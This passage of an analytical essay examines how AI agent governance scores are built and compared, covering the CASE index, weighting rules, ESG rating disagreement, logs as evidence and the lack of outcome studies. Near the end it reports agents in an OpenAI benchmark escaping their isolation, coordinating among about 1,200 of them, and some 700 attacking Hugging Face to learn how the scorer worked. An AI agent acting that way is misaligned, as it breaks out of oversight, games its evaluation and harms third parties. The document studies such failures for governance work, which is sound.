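| 0.50 | At least half of the types, on all critical agents, with measured coverage |
| 0.75 | All types, on all agents, with yearly drills for those that staff can rehearse |
| 1.00 | The same, plus measurements of how well the controls work and a new joint assessment after every material change |

CASE's evidence rules are stricter than those of the McKinsey and Deloitte surveys. Assessors can use interviews to find documents but not to replace them, and the two highest bands require drills, which provide some evidence that controls work in practice. A retailer that had a kill switch but never practised using it couldn't score 0.75 for oversight.

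The index then combines the four scores:

M = 0.6 × lowest layer score + 0.4 × mean of all four

An organisation is at level 0 if M is below 0.25. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00.

In a plain average, a surplus in one component fully offsets an equal shortfall in another, as Caperna (2023) explains in *Aggregation methods*, a set of training slides for the European Commission. The CASE formula makes such offsetting much harder because it gives the lowest layer a total weight of 0.7, with 0.6 applied directly and 0.1 through its share of the mean. The other three layers have a weight of 0.1 each.

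Telukunta and colleagues give the example of a company with good control and operations layers but a weak interaction layer. The company can improve either its control layer or its interaction layer by 0.25.

| | Control | Interaction | Oversight | Operations | Mean | M | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 1 |
| After improving control | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.40 | 1 |
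| After improving interaction | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.55 | 2 |

Both investments raise the mean equally, but improving interaction adds 0.175 to M, while improving control adds only 0.025. The paper concludes that companies should fund their weakest layer first. When two layers tie for lowest, as interaction and oversight do in the bottom row, it advises funding both, because the minimum doesn't rise until both improve.

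That advice may often be sensible, but the sevenfold difference comes entirely from the chosen weights. The formula also omits costs. If the interaction project cost ten times as much as the control project, the control project would add more points per dollar. Neither gain in M measures how many wrong refunds the project would prevent.

With the five standard scores, the level depends almost entirely on the weakest layer. If that layer scores 0.25, perfect scores in the other three give an M of 0.475, just short of level 2. If it scores 0.50, the highest possible M is 0.65, well short of level 3. The mean therefore mostly affects how companies rank within a level. An older scheme for general cybersecurity, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), follows a similar principle without a formula, advising organisations to reach the same level in all eight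 of its security strategies before moving any of them higher, because the strategies complement one another.

A company missing one layer altogether can still score higher than a company with low scores in all four. With 0 for interaction and 1.00 for everything else, a company has an M of 0.30 and reaches level 1, while a company with 0.25 in every layer has an M of 0.25. Telukunta and colleagues call the index "non-compensatory", but high scores in some layers can still partly make up for a low score in another. A stricter option was the geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, which is zero if any layer scores zero. They used it only as a check because it would have given every company in their sample the same score.

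The weakest layer's heavy weight also magnifies errors in measuring it. Two assessors score each organisation separately, and they must re-examine the evidence together only if they differ by more than one band. Suppose one gives the retailer 0.25 for interaction and the other 0.50, and both give the other layers 0.75. M is then 0.40 (level 1) from the first assessor's scores and 0.575 (level 2) from the second's. The same disagreement about a stronger layer would typically move M by just 0.025. Assessors may also give scores between the bands, so the scoring allows more judgement than the authors imply by calling it "mechanical".

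### Which layer failed in 62 incidents

The first of the three studies covers 62 failures of AI agents between 2023 and July 2026. Of these, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from companies' and researchers' own accounts, and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository. A language model extracted the details of each failure, and fixed rules assigned its primary and secondary layers. The primary layer was the earliest one that would have stopped the failure if it had worked correctly, and the secondary layers were any others that contributed.

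| CASE layer | Incidents where it was primary | Incidents where it was primary or secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 (84%) | 53 (85%) |
| Interaction | 7 (11%) | 17 (27%) |
| Oversight | 2 (3%) | 43 (69%) |
| Operations | 1 (2%) | 49 (79%) |

Telukunta and colleagues predicted that interaction or oversight would be the primary layer in a substantial share of cases. The two layers together accounted for 15%, which they report didn't support the prediction. They attribute the result to their coding rule, which assigns an incident to the control layer whenever a well-designed single agent would have avoided it, even if the reviewers also failed.

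The explanation is reasonable, but by the same rule, a properly working control layer would have stopped 84% of these failures, however poor the other layers were. The layers therefore seem to back each other up, which is a problem for an index whose score is dominated by the weakest layer.

The paper relies instead on the secondary layers. At least one appeared in 51 of the 62 incidents (82%), and the average incident involved 2.61 layers. Of the 52 control failures, 36 also involved oversight and 43 involved operations. No company's control layer works perfectly, so weaknesses in the layers behind it matter, but it is unclear how reliably anyone can identify them after an incident.

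To check the coding, the authors gave the same model two differently worded versions of the instructions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.83. It fell to 0.643 when a model from another company used the original wording. The authors call this "substantial" agreement, the customary label for values between 0.6 and 0.8, although *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch, the statisticians who proposed the labels, called their cut-offs arbitrary.

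Most of this comparison concerned which cases belonged in the study. The models disagreed on 32 of 363 candidates. That is 91% agreement, but chance alone would have produced about 75%, presumably because both models excluded most candidates. They had few disagreements about the primary layer itself. Adding another model increased the sample from 50 incidents to 62, after the first author had settled the differences.

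Agreement on the secondary layers was much worse, with an average overlap of 0.173. The overlap is the number of layers both models named, divided by the number either named. If one model names oversight and operations and the other names only operations, the overlap is 1/2. When the models agree on the primary layer, only three others remain, so any overlap above zero is at least 1/3. With an average of 0.173, the models can have named a secondary layer in common in at most about half of the incidents.

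The 82% depends on these codes, but it could still be roughly right, since two models might agree that something else went wrong without agreeing on what. The paper gives no figure for that kind of agreement. The claims about particular layers, such as operations being involved in 79% of incidents, are less secure. Hindsight may also have inflated those percentages. After a wrong refund, for example, a coder can nearly always add that a reviewer or monitoring should have caught it.

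### What 22 tools cover

In the second study, Telukunta and colleagues examined whether companies can buy the controls that CASE calls for. They read the public documentation of 22 tools for running agents and rated each tool's coverage of each layer as full, partial or none.

| CASE layer | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Interaction | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| Oversight | 8 | 10 | 4 |
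| Operations | 9 | 11 | 2 |

A tool had "full" coverage of a layer if it documented at least one of the layer's types of control in operational detail. A product with a well-described approval step could therefore have full coverage of oversight without offering a kill switch. The zero for interaction is more striking because one well-documented control would have been enough.

The tools neglected interaction, as expected. They were also expected to neglect oversight, but all seven platforms for building and running agents covered it fully, compared with one of nine monitoring tools and none of six guardrail products. A retailer that bought only a guardrail and a monitoring tool would probably have to add its own approval process.

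According to a statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between control and interaction about once in 11,000 times. The main worry is that the result also depends on which tools the authors included and what they counted as an interaction control, and the paper reports no second coder for this study.

The sample contains two Microsoft products but omits the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which mosiddi described. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) lists circuit breakers against cascading failures and a protocol for secure communication between agents. mosiddi adds that an agent can pass some of its permissions to another agent but cannot grant any it lacks. Microsoft also offers Agent Map, which shows customers' administrators how their agents relate to each other. By May 2026, Microsoft was advertising a view of a selected agent's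 connections to other agents.

These are a seller's descriptions, and a map of connections doesn't measure how errors spread along them, but a coder could reasonably have given both products at least partial credit, and perhaps given the toolkit full credit. The study supports the claim that interaction controls were rare among the tools it examined. Its statement that "nothing on the market" monitors interaction goes too far, and even among its 22 tools, three had partial coverage.

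### Thirty-five companies at the bottom of the scale

For the third study, Telukunta and colleagues applied the index to 35 companies' use of agents, based on case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. All 35 were at level 0. M ranged from 0 to 0.125, with a median of 0.075, and none showed evidence of any interaction control. The researchers had predicted low maturity but expected oversight to be the weakest layer most often. Instead, interaction was the weakest, or tied for weakest, at every company.

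They scored anything undisclosed as absent. In the terms of the AI Agent Index, this turns every "None found" into "None". If companies under-report mature practice, the rule would bias the study toward its hypothesis that scores would be low, because missing information lowers the scores. The authors argue instead that it could bias the study against their hypothesis.

Job advertisements had the opposite effect. An advertised oversight position counted as evidence of an oversight layer, so the retailer could earn credit before anyone had started the job.

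Twenty-eight of the 35 companies had the same profile: 0.25 for control, oversight and operations, and 0 for interaction. The authors treat this uniformity as a finding about current practice, but it may reflect what companies publish more than what they do. A score of 0.50 requires measured coverage of all critical agents, and the authors acknowledge that companies seldom publish this information. A company with excellent controls that describes them only in a short blog post could easily get the same 0.25 as one with three basic controls on a single agent.

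The study also estimates, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 8.6% of comparable companies have any interaction control. This uses the "rule of three", by which zero cases in a sample of 35 give an upper limit of about 3/35. The rule works if every company with such a control discloses it. Suppose instead that 30% have one and a tenth of those disclose it. Each company then has a 3% chance of showing evidence, and the chance of finding none among 35 is 0.97³⁵, or about 34%. The study could therefore plausibly find no cases even if the true share were more than three times its upper limit.

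A zero for interaction doesn't always indicate a weakness either. The paper describes the companies as running "multi-agent or tool-using systems", which would include a retailer with one refund agent that shares nothing with any other. It has no interactions between agents to control, but the bands have no entry for "not applicable". If it scored 0.75 in the other three layers, its M would be 0.225, which is level 0.

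The results also can't show whether the formula improves on a plain average. When the lowest score is zero, the 0.6 is multiplied by zero and M is just 0.4 times the mean, so a plain average would put the 35 companies in the same order. Telukunta and colleagues present this as a strength, since changing the weight on the lowest layer doesn't change the ranking. Their main result, that all 35 companies are at level 0, holds only if that weight is above 0.2, although they say their conclusions hold for any weight. The company with an M of 0.125 has a mean of 0.3125, which would put it at level 1 under a plain average.

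### How the authors defend the interaction gap

Telukunta and colleagues accept several of these limits. They describe the companies' scores as lower bounds and offer the three studies as support for the framework's structure, not as precise measurements. But they maintain that the lack of interaction controls is "a gap in kind rather than degree" and probably not a result of poor disclosure, because the tools needed for those controls don't exist.

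This argument assumes that companies always buy their controls, but large companies can build their own. The authors write that they have run a mechanism for every principle in the framework on systems at the scale of a Fortune 50 company, and their reference design includes a register of connections between agents. At least one large organisation therefore seems to have had interaction controls that the survey of 22 tools couldn't detect. The lack of such products still makes widespread use less likely, especially among smaller companies without engineers to spare.

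They also consider a more ordinary explanation, that few companies yet run large groups of agents, so there is little demand for such tools and little practice to observe. They accept that this could explain the results of both the second and third studies, but point out that interaction already played a part in 27% of the incidents. It was the primary layer in seven incidents and a secondary layer in ten. Without the secondary codes, which are unreliable, the share is 11%, which is still enough to show that such failures happen.

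Thirty of the 35 companies would reach level 1 by raising their interaction score to 0.25, which takes two of the interaction layer's eight types of control. The paper suggests a register of the connections between agents and one measurement of how the agents behave as a group. A retailer with the most common profile that already had both controls, but had never mentioned them in public, could raise its M from 0.075 to 0.25 by publishing a page about them.

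## When two organisations' scores can be compared

A retailer can raise its CASE score by publishing a web page, without changing how its agent runs, so anyone comparing two retailers needs to know how each got its score. Suppose retailers A and B both use refund agents. A is a large chain whose agent takes a million consequential actions a year (actions that change something outside the agent, such as paying a refund or changing a delivery address). B is a small shop whose agent takes ten thousand. An insurer has a governance score for each and wants to know which retailer controls its agent better.

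For a fair comparison, both scores must describe the same kind of unit and have the same scope, evidence rule, framework version and scoring rule. The agents should also have similar exposure, meaning the amount of harm they could do.

### Unit, scope, evidence and version

A's score might describe its refund agent while B's describes the whole company. B could run its refund agent well and still score badly because its marketing staff use three agents that nobody registered. Scores for a platform that both retailers use wouldn't help either, because they would be identical. The insurer is covering refunds, so it needs a score for each retailer's refund agent as deployed.

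Two scores for agents can still differ in scope. As with certificates, the insurer can compare only the tools that both assessments covered.

Which retailer scores higher can depend on the evidence assessors accept. Suppose each retailer needs the same ten controls. A has written rules for eight and logs showing that seven worked last quarter, while B has written rules for nine and logs for six. If assessors count written rules, B scores 90% and A scores 80%. If they require logs, A scores 70% and B scores 60%. If A chose an assessor who required logs and B chose one who accepted written rules, the insurer would see 70% for A and 90% for B and conclude that B was far ahead.

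Changes between versions of an index can make its scores hard to compare too. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, score how 135 countries and jurisdictions govern AI. The second edition changed the indicators and scoring so much that they don't compare its overall scores with those of the first. They compare only evidence that means the same in both editions, such as whether a country has a policy on a subject and how enforceable it is. They reclassified some of the old evidence to fit the new definitions.

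The insurer could do the same. If A met all ten controls in an old version of a framework and B met eleven of the twelve in a new one, A's 100% and B's 92% aren't comparable. But if the new version kept the old ten, the insurer can score both retailers on those, and B may well meet all ten too. If the retailers used different frameworks, the insurer would also have to check which direction any mapping between them runs.

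### A million actions and ten thousand

A's payment gateway checks 95% of its agent's consequential actions against the retailer's policy, and B's checks 80%. But A still leaves 50,000 actions a year unchecked, compared with 2,000 for B. A would have to check 99.8% of its actions to leave as few unchecked as B does.

A customer should compare the rates of unchecked actions, because her own case has a 1 in 20 chance of going unchecked at A and a 1 in 5 chance at B. An insurer that covered all losses for the same fixed premium should worry more about A, which has more unchecked actions in total, if such actions go wrong equally often at both. If the insurer charged a premium per action, A would be the better risk.

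The number of unchecked actions isn't enough to compare the two organisations either. If A's gateway skips only refunds of up to $5, while B's skips some refunds of up to $500, A can lose at most $250,000 a year on unchecked refunds and B can lose $1 million.

A publisher could adjust the score for exposure, for example by marking down a company whose agent handles more money. This would stop readers from overlooking exposure, as they easily might if it were in a footnote. But a low adjusted score could mean either weak controls or a large business, and a retailer's score could rise because it lost customers, even if its controls hadn't changed.

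Adeleke and colleagues made a similar adjustment to countries' scores in their first edition, using coefficients for each country's circumstances. In the second edition, they instead put those circumstances, such as the rule of law and data protection, in a separate group of indicators, which they say makes the results easier to interpret. The separation is only partial, because the group still has a weight of 30% in the total.

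For agents, it seems better to leave the score unadjusted and print the exposure beside it: the number of consequential actions, the share of them that go unchecked, and the largest amount the agent can pay without a check. A publisher that wants a ranking could rank agents within bands, such as those that issue 5,000 to 20,000 refunds a year of up to $500 each. It would then compare B with other small shops and A with other chains.

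### Five scoring rules and two leaders

Suppose all the other conditions hold and one assessor has scored both retailers from 0 to 1. A gets 0.9 for security, 0.8 for application and 0.1 for observability. A has strict permissions and spending limits but hardly any usable logs. B gets 0.5 for all three.

| Scoring rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three scores | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
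| Weighted mean: observability 50%, the others 25% each | 0.48 | 0.50 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.50 | B |
| Geometric mean after adding 0.5 to each score, then subtracting 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.6 × lowest score + 0.4 × mean | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |

B's total never changes because its three scores are equal. A's ranges from 0.30 to 0.60, although nothing about its agent has changed.

If security and application have equal weights and observability has weight *w*, A's weighted mean is

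0.85 − 0.75*w*

A's score equals B's 0.50 when the weight on observability, *w*, is about 47%. An assessor who gives observability less weight than that ranks A first, and a higher weight reverses the order.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls weights "essentially value judgements". That includes equal weights, which may only reflect a lack of knowledge or agreement about better ones. In a weighted mean, a weight works more like an exchange rate between indicators, although people usually think of it as an indicator's importance. Under the table's second rule, a retailer can offset a loss of 0.1 in observability with a gain of 0.2 in security.

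The handbook illustrates this kind of compensation with two imaginary countries scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four, so both have an arithmetic mean of 6. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean penalises uneven scores, which gives companies more reason to improve their weakest area. If A raised its observability from 0.1 to 0.2, its geometric mean would rise from 0.42 to 0.52 and it would overtake B. Raising its security from 0.9 to 1.0 would increase its geometric mean only to 0.43.

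Even "geometric mean" can refer to different rules. Adeleke and colleagues tested a version that adds 50 points to each score on a 100-point scale before multiplying, so that a single zero doesn't reduce the overall result to zero. The fourth rule in the table does the same on a scale from 0 to 1, and A ranks first again under it.

Adding scores at all is also open to a theoretical objection. According to the OECD handbook, a sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two indicators doesn't depend on the others. The handbook's counterexample is air pollution, where several acidifying gases together do more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects. Agent controls often fail this condition too, since an alert is much more useful to a retailer that can stop its agent. The last rule in the table, from the CASE index, allows for such dependence only roughly.

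None of the five rules is right for every purpose, because the retailers have different strengths and combining them into a single number means giving one risk more weight than another. If the insurer is mostly worried that a hidden instruction will trigger a $500 refund, A's strict limits matter more than its poor logs. B is probably the safer customer if the insurer is worried about repeated $95 refunds that nobody notices for months.

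### Averaging maturity stages

Many assessors only place a company at a stage, say from 1 to 5, although a score such as 0.9 implies that somebody has measured an amount. The OECD handbook calls a scale of stages ordinal, meaning that it gives an order but not the distance between steps. Restaurant ratings are ordinal, while temperature is on an interval scale, where equal steps are equal differences. The labels on an ordinal scale can be replaced with any others that keep the same order, so the assessment doesn't support a conclusion that depends on which labels were used.

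Averages can fail this test, as they do here for A and B.

| | Security | Application | Observability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stages labelled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.33 |
| B, same labels | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| A, stages labelled 0, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 6.33 |
| B, same labels | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.00 |

A leads with the first set of labels and B with the second. The second set is plausible, because going from no log to a basic one may help a retailer more than going from a very good log to an excellent one. But with both sets, A is ahead in security and its weakest layer is below B's.

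The lower bands in *The CASE Framework* are more than ordinal because they depend on the share of control types in place. The step from 0.75 to 1.00 depends instead on adding measurements and new assessments. It raises a company's mean by the same amount as the first step, although nothing shows that the two steps are worth the same.

A ban on averaging stages would be too strict. If company A were at stage 5 in every layer and company B at stage 2, no sensible set of labels would put B ahead. A publisher that averages stages could recalculate its ranking with a few other sets of labels and report which companies swap places.

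### How far a ranking can move

The OECD handbook recommends tests like this for every choice behind a composite score, including which indicators to use, how to fill gaps in the data, and how to weight and combine the results. It shows how weights affect the rankings of 23 countries in an older technology index. Finland came first under all five weighting methods, while Norway ranged from fifth to sixteenth.

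Adeleke and colleagues tested 47 versions of their ranking. Geometric averaging was among the choices that changed the ranking most, largely because many countries had zeros on some indicators. Even among versions with linear scales, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. The published results therefore include a range of ranks for each country. Norway is first throughout its range, but China, which is 42nd in the main ranking, could be from 40th to 72nd.

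These ranges leave out every version that uses geometric averaging, as well as each country's highest and lowest ranks. Adeleke and colleagues explain that the remaining versions are closest to the index's own method and easier to interpret. That is a fair reason, but without geometric averaging the ranges are of no use to a reader who doubts that strength in one area should offset weakness in another.

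Individual organisations can move even further. The *benefit of the doubt* method gives each organisation the weights that produce its highest score. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, tried it as an alternative to equal weights. One organisation rose from 34th to second because the method concentrated on its one great strength, and another fell from eighth to 32nd. A more robust variant ranked them tenth and eighth respectively. If the insurer used the basic method on A and B alone, they would tie at the top, because the method could put all of A's weight on security and all of B's on observability.

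But scoring rules don't always matter this much. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, ranked countries by both the ordinary and the geometric mean of their scores. The rank correlation was 0.982, where 1 means an identical order, and countries moved about one place on average. Italy moved most, from 24th to 29th, because its scores, like A's, are uneven, with 55 points for its research environment and only 5 for the readiness of its professions. A buyer can therefore often guess which companies' ranks depend most on the scoring rule by looking for companies with one very low score.

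*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for the governance of robots and similar systems, recommends ranking systems under at least three sets of weights, flagging any that change places, and publishing the separate scores beside the total. A would rank first under equal weights and under security-heavy weights, but B would rank first if observability had half the total weight, so the publisher would flag the pair.

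### What ESG raters disagree about

Investors have faced this problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

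Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. The explanations for the refund agent are invented.

| Source | What differs between two raters | For the refund agent | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How they measure the same thing | One reads the approval rule, the other submits a refund of $101 | 56% |
| Scope | Which things they cover | Only one looks at suppliers | 38% |
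| Weight | How much each thing counts | Observability counts for a third or a half | 6% |

To separate these sources, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety, and averaged each rater's indicators within a category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each rater's overall scores. Scope is the part of the difference between two raters' scores that comes from categories only one of them covers. Measurement is the difference that remains in the shared categories when both raters are given the same weights, and weight is the rest.

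If indices of agents behave similarly, agreeing on weights would achieve little. Publishers would do better to agree on what counts as evidence that an approval step works.

The 6% is an average over 924 companies, so the changes could still be large for a few with very uneven scores. It is therefore consistent with the example of A and B, where weights could decide the order. The calculation also treats every rating as a weighted sum. This reproduces the ratings fairly well, but the study can't show how much two raters would disagree if one used a mean and the other a weakest-layer rule.

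The percentages for measurement and scope depend partly on how the researchers drew up the categories. When they used 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60%, because more of the differences fell within a category. Berg and colleagues note that if they had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope. In an alternative statistical analysis, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little, so the small effect of weight is the most secure of the three results.

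The figures would probably be different for agents. ESG raters all rate companies, while the instruments for AI rate products, laboratories, management systems and whole organisations, so scope could easily account for more than 38% of the disagreement between AI instruments. Suppliers also pay for certificates such as AIUC-1 and can choose a lenient auditor. The study doesn't cover that problem, because investors pay for ESG ratings.

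Agent governance should be easier to rate than ESG in one respect, because many of its controls have a result that two assessors can check. A refund of $101 either waits for approval or it doesn't, and assessors who ran that test on the same agent should mostly agree. But Berg (2025) points out in *Aggregate Confusion*, a summary of the research, that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, whereas a credit rater can eventually see whether a borrower defaulted. Agent governance has no single outcome either, because a wrong refund, a leaked address and an unfair refusal are different failures.

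MSCI, one of the six raters, builds exposure into its scores by rating how relevant each issue is to a company as well as how well the company manages it. These relevance ratings in effect give every company its own weights, and no other rater in the study had an equivalent. Scope accounted for 68% of MSCI's disagreement with the others, and MSCI was the only rater for which scope mattered more than measurement. MSCI may be right that exposure matters, but its scores are harder to reconcile with the other raters' scores.

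The study also found a halo effect. A company that scored highly with a rater in one category tended to score highly with the same rater in others, and this explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that each analyst covers certain companies and forms a general opinion of them. Another is that some raters won't give a good score on a question a company leaves unanswered, however well it performs. The insurer therefore can't rely on averaging several indices to remove their errors, because if all of them marked A down for not answering questionnaires, that would lower A's average too.

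### Uses that need weaker assumptions

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores carry useful information despite the noise, especially about stock returns. They oppose making all raters use one method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and companies would learn to manipulate it. Berg and colleagues (2022) recommend standardising what companies disclose instead. For agents, every retailer could report the number of unchecked actions and how long staff took to stop the agent in the last drill, while publishers could still score those facts differently.

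Some uses of a score also require much less agreement than a ranking does, such as publishing the three layer scores as a profile without a total. The insurer can then see that A is strong on limits and weak on logs, and nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. If a third retailer, C, had 0.6 for security, 0.6 for application and 0.5 for observability, the insurer could rank it above B, since C is at least as good in every layer, but couldn't rank it against A without choosing a rule. Profiles therefore leave some pairs unranked, which will disappoint a buyer who wants a winner but is more accurate than a ranking that depends on the weights.

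A minimum threshold suits an insurer that only has to decide whom to cover. If the insurer requires at least 0.4 in every layer, B qualifies and A doesn't, however good A's security is. The rule needs no weights, and it works with stages because it uses only their order. But the insurer still has to justify the 0.4, and assessors' errors can easily change the result for companies close to it. A threshold that is adequate for B's ten thousand actions may be too low for A's million.

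Scores are often safest to use for tracking one company over time. Suppose A's observability score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in a year. If the same assessor used the same rules both times, any habit of scoring A too generously affects both results and mostly cancels out. A's board can then see that the logs have improved without knowing B's score.

The framework version and the evidence still have to stay the same, or A's score could rise just because it disclosed more. Exposure also has to be considered. If A's gateway goes from checking 95% of actions to 96% while its agent's workload doubles to two million actions, coverage improves but the number of unchecked actions rises from 50,000 to 80,000.

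## Whether better control scores predict fewer failures

A good control score is usually evidence that a control exists, sometimes that it operated, and hardly ever that it reduced harm. For example, a retailer that cuts its number of unchecked refunds may still lose as much money as before, because the checks could be missing the refunds that go wrong.

### From a written rule to fewer wrong refunds

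| Claim | Evidence that can support it | For approval of refunds above $100 |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | Documents and settings | The policy, and the limit in the payment gateway |
| It operated | Logs and drills | An approval for every larger refund last quarter; a test refund of $101 that waited |
| It reduced harm | A comparison with what would have happened without it | Fewer wrong refunds than in similar cases with no approval step |

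The number of refunds that staff reject can't replace the comparison in the last row. If staff reject 12 of 1,200 requests, the retailer can't conclude that it prevented 12 losses, because some of those customers may have had broken kettles. Staff may also have approved 50 bad requests among the rest. Zero rejections would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that the agent proposes only good refunds or that the night shift approves everything.

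A retailer can measure the effect of a single control with an experiment. It could plant 160 invalid requests among the real ones. For a random half, the approval screen would show the photograph and the policy clause, and for the other half only the agent's summary. If the fuller screen raises the share of invalid requests that staff catch from 60% to 80%, an experiment of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It wouldn't measure how much money the control saves, because that also depends on how many invalid requests customers send.

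### When a log can answer the question

Logs are the usual evidence that a control operated, but even a complete and unaltered log may not show whether it did. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test for yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a person could have intervened. A record is enough to answer such a question only if a single procedure, using only the record, always gives the true answer.

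The retailer's log might show a $140 refund proposed at 14:03:10 and paid at 14:03:12. It would show the same thing whether a supervisor with the authority to stop the refund was watching the screen or the supervisor's login had expired. Any procedure that uses only the log must therefore give the same answer in both cases about whether the supervisor could have stopped the refund, and that answer will be wrong in one of them, even if the log is tamper-proof.

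Janssen concludes that the record needs two additions. The first is typing, which labels events with the relevant category, such as marking a piece of text as a customer's personal data. The second is the relation between events, such as that an approval covered this refund and was still valid when the agent used it. The questions in the table are Janssen's, and the retail versions are invented.

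| Question | What a bare log leaves out | For the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company's systems? | The type of data and of destination | Did the agent's email contain another customer's address? |
| Could a person intervene? | Who had authority, and for how long | Could anyone have stopped the payment in those two seconds? |
| Did an information barrier hold? | The link between what one agent read and another sent | Did the marketing agent use details from a complaint? |
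| Was delegated authority valid? | Its scope, expiry and withdrawal | Did the token still cover this order? |

The reasoning is sound but partly true by definition, because Janssen defines a bare log as one without this information. How much it matters depends on how little companies' logs record. A trace that stores the permission and approval status of every tool call, as some researchers already recommend, would meet part of the criterion. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if logs in use already include both legal categories and links between events, and has designed an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a bare log, one using a log with links, and one using a log with both links and legal categories. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the fullest log, the criterion would be false or trivial.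 Janssen hadn't run the experiment when the design came out in July 2026.

Passing the test doesn't prove good oversight, because someone can label a record falsely. The test also doesn't cover fairness or robustness, because they concern patterns across many cases. A passing record shows only that the control operated. For example, it could show that a supervisor was able to stop 900 wrong refunds but stopped none of them.

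### The missing outcome studies

None of the frameworks, certificates and indices described so far comes with a published comparison of real incident rates between high-scoring and low-scoring organisations. Acharya's incident rates come from a simulation. The 62 incidents behind the CASE index include no agents that ran without trouble, so they can't show whether good controls make incidents rarer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood.

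One obstacle is sample size. If a certificate halved the 8% incident rate in McKinsey's survey, a study would need roughly 1,100 companies, half of them certified, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That total is more than twice McKinsey's sample.

Incident counts are a poor measure of harm because better monitoring finds more incidents. If retailer A makes 100 wrong refunds and discovers 80, while retailer B makes 300 and discovers 30, A reports more incidents even though it made fewer errors. Comparing the reported counts could therefore make better monitoring appear to cause wrong refunds.

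The cybersecurity industry has had longer to collect this kind of evidence. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their cyber claims. Organisations that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were nearly six times less likely to have had an incident than those that didn't. Those that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were only 1.4 times less likely to have had one, even when they used it widely.

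Marsh McLennan sells insurance broking and security advice, so it gains if companies take the results seriously. Its study also compared companies that differ in other ways, and a company that configures its servers well probably does much else well too. Still, the study is a reason not to dismiss questionnaires altogether, because self-reported answers did carry information about later losses. Perhaps that is because an applicant that misstates its controls to an insurer could lose its cover, a risk that a retailer answering a consultant's maturity survey doesn't face. The gap between six and 1.4 also suggests that an index which gives every control one point would leave out much of the information that predicts losses.

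The best-known figure on certification comes from the UK government, which reports 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme. The government also promotes the scheme, and the figure doesn't separate the effect of the controls from the habits of the organisations that choose to adopt them. I expect the controls explain some of the difference, but the figure doesn't show how much.

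Security ratings based on outside observation have predicted incidents fairly well. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues used 258 features of organisations' networks, including misconfigured servers and signs of malicious traffic, to predict which organisations would appear in incident reports. They correctly flagged about 90% of those that did and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. How useful this is depends on how common incidents are. If 20 of 1,000 suppliers have a breach in a year, the method flags 18 of them along with 98 that have none, so only about 16% of flagged suppliers have a breach. An insurer with thousands of customers can reflect that difference in risk in its premiums, but a retailer that rejected every flagged supplier would turn away more than five that would have had no breach for each one that would have had one.

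None of these results carries over directly to agents. Outsiders can scan a server, but they can't see whether an employee looks at the photograph before approving a refund. Security companies have also recorded patterns in server attacks for decades, while an agent's supplier may replace its model twice in a year.

### What an index would have recorded in 2026

Individual incidents can't give a failure rate, but they can show whether a checklist, a live test or a review of logs could have found the weakness beforehand. The three cases below all involve OpenAI, but that doesn't make it the worst-controlled company. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Disclosure is uneven even within one company. According to the technology site TNW, OpenAI withheld a known breakout by its agents in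 May while a later one was in the news. An index that counted published incidents would have given OpenAI a better score because it withheld the earlier one.

The later incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It happened during OpenAI's own testing, not in customer use. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for six days at OpenAI's offices, without payment from the company, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some agents received impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

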